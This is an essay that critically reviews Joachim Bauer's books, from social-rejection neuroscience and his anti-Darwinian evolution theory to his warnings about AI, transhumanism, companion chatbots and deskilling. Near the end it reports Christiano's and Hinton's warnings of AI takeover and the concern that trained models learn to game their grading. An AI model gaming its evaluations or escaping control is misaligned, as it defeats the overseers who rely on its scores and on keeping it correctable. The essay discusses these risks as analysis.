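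*Does Rejection Hurt?* (2003), by Naomi Eisenberger, Matthew Lieberman and Kipling Williams, describes the key experiment. Thirteen students each played a computer game of catch in a brain scanner with two other players, who were in fact part of the program. At first the students only watched, because of a supposed technical fault. They then joined in, and in the last round the others stopped throwing them the ball. The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region also active when physical pain feels unpleasant, was more active when the students were excluded than when they were included. Students with a larger increase reported more distress afterwards.

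The correlation with distress was 0.88, which is implausibly high for thirteen people. In 2009 Edward Vul and colleagues used it as their opening example of a common problem in brain imaging, where researchers pick out the spots that correlate best and then report the correlation for those spots. The region also responds to surprise and conflict, so its activity could reflect the surprise of being dropped from a game.

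In 2011 Ethan Kross and colleagues seemed to strengthen the case. They showed 40 people photographs of a partner who had recently left them, and at other times applied painful heat to their arms. Both activated the cingulate and even areas that register bodily sensation. But in 2014 Choong-Wan Woo, Kross, Tor Wager and colleagues followed up with 60 participants and compared the fine patterns of activity within those areas. A computer could recognise heat pain from its pattern with 92% accuracy and rejection with 80%, but neither pattern helped it detect the other experience.

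Lieberman and Eisenberger answered in 2015 that a large database of scans tied the dorsal cingulate to pain more than to anything else. Wager and others replied that the two had misread the database. A 2021 meta-analysis of 53 studies using the ball game found no consistent activity in that region. Rejection hurts in the ordinary sense of the word, but it probably doesn't share a brain signature with the pain of a burn.

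Bauer could give up the shared signature and keep the link between exclusion and violence, for which there is separate evidence. In experiments by Jean Twenge and colleagues (2001), people who were told that nobody wanted to work with them, or that they would end up alone, blasted opponents with louder noise. However, the rejected participants did not report feeling much worse, and their mood did not explain their aggression. Later work from the same circle found that exclusion could even dull physical pain, which is awkward for a theory in which pain causes the aggression. In other studies, rejected people tried harder to make friends.

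School shootings, which Bauer discusses at length, raise a further problem. Mark Leary and colleagues found in 2003 that rejection had preceded 13 of 15 American cases, but many pupils are rejected and almost none of them shoot anyone. There is also evidence that unprovoked attack can be rewarding in itself, at least in mice, since some males learn to prefer a place where they have beaten a weaker intruder.

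Bauer extends the theory to prehistory. He describes early hunter-gatherers as mostly peaceful and egalitarian, and attributes much of the later violence to the scarcity and property that came with farming. Archaeological evidence only partly supports this. At Jebel Sahaba in Sudan, a cemetery more than 13,000 years old, about two-thirds of the 61 skeletons bear wounds. The researchers who re-examined them suspect that a changing climate had made food scarce, which would support Bauer's link between scarcity and violence but place it before farming.

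### The quarrel with Darwinism

Bauer's objection to the idea of innate aggression led him to evolutionary theory, above all to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976). In a radio lecture, *Aus der Werkstatt der Evolution* (2008), Bauer called it nonsense that genes are selfish. He argued that a gene can do nothing without many helper molecules and constantly responds to signals from outside, so he preferred to call genes "cooperators and communicators". He also thought Dawkins's view suited an economic order based on egoism.

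Dawkins, however, used *selfish* as a metaphor. He meant that natural selection favours genes that get more copies of themselves into later generations, and such genes can produce animals that cooperate, especially with relatives. Facts about how cells switch genes on do not contradict this.

In *Das kooperative Gen* (2008), Bauer sets out his alternative and attacks three "dogmas": that genetic changes are purely random in kind and timing, that species change only slowly and steadily, and that selection favors only maximum reproduction. He relies mainly on the work of Barbara McClintock, the American geneticist who discovered in the 1940s that some pieces of DNA in maize, called transposable elements or transposons, can move to new places in the genome. She received the Nobel Prize for this discovery in 1983.

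In Bauer's theory, cells normally keep their transposons "on a leash", which is why species stay stable for millions of years. Under severe and lasting environmental stress, such as the climatic disasters behind the great mass extinctions, cells release them. The transposons then rearrange the genome and duplicate genes, especially those the organism has used heavily. The cell protects its old stock of essential genes and permits random mutation mainly in the new copies. New species therefore appear in bursts, according to rules within the organism, and chance and selection play a secondary role.

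The Konstanz evolutionary biologist Axel Meyer reviewed the book in the newspaper *Handelsblatt* in December 2008, under the heading "Stupid stuff about Darwin". derStandard.at's *Können Gene kooperieren?* (2009) reports that Meyer found "deepest incomprehension" in it and said he would fail Bauer in an examination. Bauer replied that such intolerance reminded him of ayatollahs, and that Meyer did not know the newer research.

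Other biologists the Austrian paper asked were calmer but mostly agreed with Meyer. Andrea Barta, a molecular biologist in Vienna, said that the mechanisms Bauer described are just mutations. Kurt Kotrschal objected that knowing more about regulation within DNA does not show that cells release or block particular stretches for mutation. The American biologist Sean Carroll pointed out that species die out all the time. The palaeontologist David Raup had estimated that the five great mass extinctions account for only about 4% of all extinctions.

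Many of Bauer's facts are right. Transposons exist in huge numbers, stress can activate them, and gene duplication has been a major source of new genes. But biologists call mutations random because whether a mutation occurs does not depend on whether it would be useful. This definition has never required mutations to be equally likely everywhere or at all times, so a burst of them under stress is compatible with Darwinism.

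The rules that Bauer sees in the genome also have simpler explanations. Essential genes stay the same over hundreds of millions of years because individuals with damaged versions leave fewer descendants. A spare copy can change freely because the original still does the job. One kind of duplication copies heavily used genes more often because it works from RNA transcripts, and active genes produce more of these. Most of the resulting copies are useless. None of this requires a cell to control where mutations occur, and *Selfish gene*, a blog post otherwise hostile to Dawkins's metaphor, criticizes the claim of such control for lacking experimental support. Transposons are also an odd choice of central example for a book on cooperation, since biologists have treated them since 1980 as the clearest example of selfish DNA, which spreads whether or not it helps its host.

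Bauer says that common descent is beyond doubt and that creationism and intelligent design have no scientific basis. For the 2010 paperback, he kept his theory but changed the subtitle from "Farewell to Darwinism" to "Evolution as a creative process", because readers had thought he was arguing against evolution itself.

His view of Darwin is less clear. In 2006 he wrote that Darwin considered the will to fight a basic property of all living things, but by 2011 he was praising Darwin for placing the need for attachment above aggression. In the radio lecture he presented both sides, but he also quoted Darwin's call for "open competition" among all men as proof of Social Darwinism. He did not quote the next sentence of *The Descent of Man*, where Darwin says that other influences matter more to the highest part of human nature than the struggle for existence.

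### School, work and free will

*Lob der Schule* applies the theory of motivation to the classroom. Its title echoes Bernhard Bueb's *Lob der Disziplin* ("In Praise of Discipline"), a bestseller of the previous year that called for firmer authority. Bauer argues that children make an effort for people who take notice of them, so they need a good relationship with their teacher to learn. He wants teachers to combine understanding with leadership, and parents to back them up. His surveys of teachers fit the book's concern with bad relationships at school, but they measured teachers' health, not pupils' learning. Other research finds that pupils who get on well with their teachers tend to do better, though this may be partly because pupils who do well are easier to get on with.

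In *Arbeit*, Bauer treats work as another source of resonance. People see in their work what they can do, and others recognize them for it. When effort brings too little reward, or constant interruptions and insecure contracts wear people down, this need for resonance goes unmet and they become ill. The book draws on research on effort and reward that Bauer's group had used with teachers. Large studies that followed employees for years have since supported this part of the book by linking an imbalance of effort and reward to a higher risk of depression. It is harder to show that a lack of resonance causes the depression, because poor pay and fear of dismissal could do harm on their own.

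*Selbststeuerung* defends free will. Some prominent German brain researchers, among them Gerhard Roth and Wolf Singer, had argued that the brain decides before the person does. They could point to Benjamin Libet's experiments of the 1980s, in which electrical activity in the brain began building about a third of a second before people were aware of wanting to move a finger. Bauer had already discussed moral responsibility in *Schmerzgrenze*. He understands freedom as the ability to pause, weigh up alternatives and act on long-term aims, which he locates largely in the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. In his view, this ability develops through upbringing and needs practice. He sees self-control in this sense as a way of looking after oneself, distinct from mere self-denial.

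Libet's result is a poor argument against freedom of this kind, because moving a finger at a random moment involves no reasons to weigh. In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues also showed that the early build-up may be random background activity that happens to trigger a movement, rather than a decision. A person who reflects before acting has more control than one who does not, but Bauer's defence does not settle the older philosophical question of whether that person is free if the reflection itself has causes they never chose. Many philosophers say yes, but others disagree. Bauer's emphasis on upbringing makes the problem harder, since children do not choose the adults who train their self-control.

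Bauer takes the idea of resonance furthest in *Wie wir werden, wer wir sind*, where he argues that infants are born without a self and acquire one from the way other people respond to them. This thesis also underlies his later warnings about digital life. In *Fühlen, was die Welt fühlt*, written during the Covid pandemic, he proposes rediscovering empathy with nature as an answer to the ecological crisis.

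## How he came to write on AI, and what he argues

Bauer came to AI through his theory that infants acquire a self from the way other people respond to them. If he is right, anything that replaces those people is a danger. He still holds the theory. *Wer bin ich*, hpd's December 2026 review of a conference volume, describes his essay on "self networks", the brain structures that store people's picture of themselves. He argues that early contact with carers shapes these networks.

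Bauer has also given personal reasons for writing about AI. He dedicated *Realitätsverlust* (2023) to his two grandchildren and their generation. At the start of *Menschlichkeit in digitalen Zeiten* ("Humanity in Digital Times", 2026), he recalls how a granddaughter, then nearly four, handed him a scribbled "ticket" for writing too much at the computer. Bauer, who is not a computer scientist, explains in the preface that as a neuroscientist, doctor and psychiatrist he worries most about what digital products do to families, schools, health care and people's idea of themselves.

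Experiments with small children support part of his reasoning. In a study of 50 infants and toddlers, Sarah Myruski and colleagues found that the children became more distressed when their mothers stopped playing with them to look at a phone. It is less clear that children need a person to be physically present, as Bauer maintains, and not just responsive. In 2014 Sarah Roseberry and colleagues taught new verbs to 36 two-year-olds, who learned both from a person in the room and from a live video call, but not from a recording. If responsiveness is what matters, video calls with a grandparent are no threat, but a chatbot that responds to everything may be a more effective substitute for people than Bauer's emphasis on the body suggests.

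### Digital mysticism

In *Realitätsverlust*, Bauer says that anyone who is physically present but mentally elsewhere has lost a little reality. An early example in the book is a railway dispatcher who played a game on his phone during a night shift, after which two trains collided and twelve people died. The details match the 2016 crash at Bad Aibling in Bavaria. Bauer thinks whole societies are withdrawing in the same way into social media, video games and virtual worlds. He calls the faith behind this "digital mysticism" and compares it to the medieval belief in an afterlife.

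The medieval Church, he writes, told poor and powerless people that this world was a vale of tears and promised them eternal life in another. Stained-glass windows made the promise vivid to people who could not read. Believers bought indulgences to improve their standing in the next world, as players now buy advantages in games. They revealed their secrets in confession, as users now hand over their data. Bauer also finds contempt for the natural body in both systems. In his view, the Enlightenment gave people reality back, because they saw that they were the equals of nobles and priests and could improve this world. He fears that technology companies are undoing this by luring away the young people whom society needs to solve its problems.

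The parallel is most convincing on money and surveillance, and weaker as history. Bauer cites the mystic Meister Eckhart as a sign of how absent medieval minds were, but Eckhart taught that people could find God in this life, and the pope condemned some of his teachings in 1329. Also, nobody could check the Church's promise, whereas customers soon find out whether a virtual world is worth living in. Bauer expected an imminent breakthrough for the metaverse, a shared virtual world for work and leisure. That has not happened, and Meta, which renamed itself after the idea in 2021, has since shifted its attention to AI.

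Bauer relies on a survey by Hamburg's university hospital and the health insurer DAK for the scale of the escape. Nouveau Monde's *Médias numériques* quotes him as saying that more than 1.2 million Germans aged 10 to 17 spent over four hours a day on social media, and that over 23% met World Health Organization criteria for risky or pathological use. Only about 7% were in the pathological group. The WHO recognises a disorder for gaming but none for social media, so the researchers adapted the gaming criteria. The survey also cannot show whether social media makes children unhappy or unhappy children turn to it. Bauer himself says that children who are doing well are usually mentally present, and that a child who suddenly seems absent is probably struggling with something in real life.

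Chatbots are a smaller topic in the 2023 book. Bauer's motto for them describes helping healthy people to walk until they can no longer walk, and to think until they can no longer think. He objects that ChatGPT users cannot check where its answers come from. That was largely true in early 2023, but many chatbots now search the web and link to pages, though these do not always support the answer.

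The article from Nouveau Monde is a favourable, unsigned review that first appeared on the Swiss site Schweizer Standpunkt. The reviewer praises Bauer for expressing a widespread unease and compares the technology companies to the tobacco industry of the 1950s, but does not test his claims. The publisher advertises the book as nominated for the broadcaster NDR's non-fiction prize, without giving the year or saying whether it was shortlisted, so the nomination remains unconfirmed.

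### The transhumanists

Bauer considers transhumanism the most complete form of digital mysticism. Transhumanism is the view that technology should enhance human beings and may eventually replace the biological body. He says transhumanists regard a person as a machine run by algorithms, and want to improve the body first and later transfer the mind to a computer ("mind uploading"), where it could live forever in a simulated world. He counts the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Chalmers, and Yuval Harari among the believers. He says almost all leading transhumanists come from the English-speaking world, and he connects their views with its harsh economies. However, Bostrom is Swedish and Harari is Israeli.

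Kurzweil fits the description, and Bostrom fits it in part. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and has defended human enhancement, but he is best known for *Superintelligence* (2014), a book-length warning about AI. His 2003 simulation argument leaves open whether we live in a simulation. It concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations die out before they can simulate people like us, almost none that could do so want to, or we almost certainly live in a simulation.

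Bauer has mistaken the historian Harari's account of transhumanist ideas for a belief in them. In *Homo Deus*, Harari describes the idea that organisms are algorithms as the prevailing scientific dogma and traces where it might lead, but he ends by asking whether life really is just data processing. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

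He also misreads Chalmers, presenting him as claiming that a higher power simulates our world. In *Realität+* (2023), the German edition of *Reality+*, Chalmers writes that our world could be virtual, but says he does not claim that it is. Bauer quotes a passage set in 2095, after war and climate change have wrecked the Earth, as evidence that Chalmers expects the apocalypse soon. But the passage is a thought experiment about whether to prefer a wretched physical life or a virtual one.

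The two men do have an important disagreement about life in virtual worlds. Chalmers argues that events there really happen and that people could in principle live fully meaningful lives there, though he expects terrible things as well as wonderful ones. Bauer considers such a life an escape from reality. Like Bauer, Thore Freitag is suspicious of the book, and in *Ein Leben als Sim* he accuses Chalmers of straying into transhumanism.

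### Andreessen and Kurzweil

In the 2026 book Bauer looks more closely at the writings of powerful people in Silicon Valley. Marc Andreessen, an investor who helped develop early web browsers, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. Bauer quotes its praise of growth, free markets and aggression, and its list of "enemies", which includes sustainability, tech ethics and the United Nations' development goals. His best discovery is the source of a passage on beauty and struggle, which Andreessen attributes only to a manifesto from another time and place. The passage comes from Filippo Tommaso Marinetti's *Futurist Manifesto* of 1909, which also glorified war and contempt for women. Marinetti later allied himself with Mussolini.

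Andreessen did borrow from Marinetti, but he did not hide it as thoroughly as Bauer suggests, because he lists Marinetti among his "patron saints" at the end. Bauer also quotes Andreessen as approving of wealth, fame and revenge as motives, but leaves out the next sentence, in which Andreessen says he believes even more in intrinsic motives, such as the satisfaction of building something new. Bauer had cut short a quotation from Darwin in much the same way.

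One investor can't speak for a whole industry, as Bauer's own reading of Kurzweil shows. Bauer finds Kurzweil likeable, and notes that he supports the UN's earlier development goals and thinks time with family and friends gives life meaning. But Bauer objects to Kurzweil's plan to rebuild the brain so that it can do more than biology allows, until the self no longer depends on the body's survival. Bauer calls this the abolition of the biological human being, while Kurzweil sees it as an extension of human life that people will welcome. People might not be entirely free to refuse, though, since those who did could find it hard to compete for work with those who had accepted.

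### Does a mind need a living body?

Bauer's main argument against uploading is that consciousness and intelligence developed in living beings and make no sense without a living body. He writes that the mind occupies the whole body, not just the brain, and that intelligence originates in the experience of physical action. This is a strong form of embodied cognition, the view that thinking depends on having and using a body.

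In his best-known argument for the opposite view, Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing a person's nerve cells one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the cells did. The person's behaviour would stay the same throughout. If consciousness depended on living cells, it would either vanish at the loss of a single cell or fade while the person went on insisting that colours looked as bright as ever. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that a person with a brain of chips would be conscious. If so, a good enough simulation of a brain could be conscious too.

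The argument assumes that a chip could do everything that matters in a nerve cell. But nerve cells also respond to hormones and have to keep themselves alive, and the neuroscientist Anil Seth suspects that consciousness is rooted in this regulation of the living body. This supports Bauer's position better than his appeal to evolution does, because consciousness could have arisen first in living things and still arise elsewhere. People with almost complete paralysis remain conscious, so consciousness cannot depend on moving the body from one moment to the next. But they are still alive, so their case does not refute Bauer.

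Bauer and Chalmers disagree less about today's chatbots than Bauer's polemic suggests. Chalmers's argument is about a copy of a whole brain, not a language model, and in 2023 he put the chance that the language models of the time were conscious at under 10%.

Bauer's claim about intelligence is easier to test. He says AI has no sense organs and no knowledge of the world. He says its makers feed it text cut into tokens (words or parts of words), and its inner layers store how likely tokens are to follow one another. Much of this is right. Language models first learn by predicting the next token, they sometimes invent facts, and their makers understand only part of what happens inside them.

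But a model cannot store such probabilities, because almost every long passage is new. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights until the network can calculate a probability for text that was not in its training data. The designers choose the procedure that adjusts these weights, but Bauer mistakenly writes that they set the weights themselves. Most leading models also learn from images, and developers train them further by rewarding correct solutions to problems, so they no longer learn only by imitating text.

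Predicting text well can also lead a network to represent what the text is about. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered that representation, the network's predictions changed to match. Such representations can be faulty. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a model on New York taxi journeys. It gave nearly perfect directions, but the street map implied by its answers contained impossible roads, and the model performed badly when detours were needed.

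By late 2026 it was hard to maintain that intelligence requires a living body, at least if intelligence includes solving difficult problems. That October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991, as the company reported in "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding". Bauer could answer that mathematics needs a body less than any other subject does. Results on ordinary work are more mixed. Anthropic's November announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 reports a score of 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test made up of real freelance projects, so on most of the projects its work was still not as good as a human professional's.

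Bauer cites Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who says that current AI does not understand the world. But LeCun is trying to build machines that do, partly by having them learn from video, so he does not share Bauer's view that only living beings can understand it. The neuroinformatician Christoph von der Malsburg is somewhat closer to Bauer. In the September 2026 hpd interview *Gegenwärtige KI ist nur ein gefährliches Spielzeug in der Hand des Menschen*, he argues that machines cannot become truly autonomous without roots in a real and social environment. But a robot might one day have such roots without being alive.

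### Companions and lost skills

Bauer's argument is stronger on how chatbots affect people. He writes that users of companion apps choose the voice, sex, age and character of a partner they can carry on their phone. They know that it is software, but the feeling of a relationship with a living being prevails. Because the companies earn money by keeping customers attached, he expects severe dependence and mental disorders, and in extreme cases suicide or murder. Rhein-Zeitung's *Mein Freund, der Chatbot* (2026) reports similar concerns among experts in Germany about "buddy AIs" for children, which are most tempting to children with little support around them.

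Parents in the United States have sued OpenAI and Character.AI over the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. Such cases show that the danger is serious but not how common it is. In a four-week trial with 981 adults, researchers at MIT and OpenAI found that people who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But the participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led them to use it more. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that a conversation with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as one with a person, at least in the short term.

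Bauer exaggerates when he calls the digital world a lawless space, like a road network with no speed limits or driving licences. The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative systems, and California has required safeguards in companion chatbots since January 2026. He could more fairly complain that enforcement is weak.

Bauer argues that pupils write essays to learn to think, so it does not matter that AI writes better ones. He says that people who use AI for mental work demonstrably reduce their brain activity and learn less, and he calls the long-term result "creeping stupefaction". The results of two well-known experiments fit his description.

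In 2025 Nataliya Kosmyna's group at MIT asked 54 people, mostly students, to write short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help, and recorded their brains' electrical activity. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connections between brain regions, and after the first session most of them could not quote a sentence from the essay they had just written. Only 18 people came back for the final session, in which the groups swapped methods. Less brain activity during a task may mean only that the task was easier. Bauer remarks that using AI is the opposite of what doctors recommend for preventing dementia, but a few short writing sessions provide no evidence about dementia.

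Hamsa Bastani and colleagues conducted a larger experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish secondary school. Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more problems correctly than pupils without one, but did 17% worse in an exam taken without it. This strongly supports Bauer. But another group, whose chatbot was instructed to offer hints instead of answers, did about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI. In a Harvard physics course, 194 students learned more with a carefully designed AI tutor than in class. The harm seems to depend on whether the software does the thinking for the pupil.

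These experiments tested whether people learned a skill, not whether they lost one they already had. A study of Polish doctors addresses such a loss more directly. Before their clinics introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The study involved only 19 doctors, and because it was observational, other changes may have contributed to the drop.

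### Extinction and the "real dangers"

Bauer sees promises of eternal life and warnings of human extinction as parts of the same sales campaign, with which Silicon Valley tries to impress humanity as only religions did before. He describes the warnings as claims that computers will become conscious and then deliberately wipe people out. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did sign a statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and such warnings can make a product look powerful. But the industry is divided. Andreessen puts "existential risk" first in his list of enemies, and Bauer leaves it out of his selection from that list.

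Some of the gravest warnings about AI come from people with no AI product to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, Forbes Australia reported in November 2026, he said that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, told the same audience that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

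Neither man's warning depends on conscious machines. Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, so they learn to game the grading. A capable system with the wrong goal could do great harm without feeling anything. So even if Bauer is right that machines cannot be conscious, he has not answered the warning. Christiano's figure of three years is one expert's estimate, and LeCun has long dismissed such fears.

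Bauer concedes that digitalisation is irreversible and that AI can serve people well, for example in brain-computer interfaces for neurological patients. His chapter on the "real dangers" of AI covers the disappearance of personal responsibility, the consumption of energy and water, the transformation of work, and the "theft" of copyright.

Courts have partly supported the charge of theft. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised German song lyrics. In the United States, a judge found that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated ones. The International Energy Agency estimated that all data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and expected their consumption to more than double by 2030. AI's effect on work is harder to isolate, although a 2025 Stanford study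 found that employment had fallen among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI.

The loss of responsibility is the danger closest to the warnings that Bauer rejects. A doctor or official who follows a system's advice without being able to judge it is responsible in name only. As people hand over more decisions in this way, they become less able to notice and correct a system pursuing the wrong goal.
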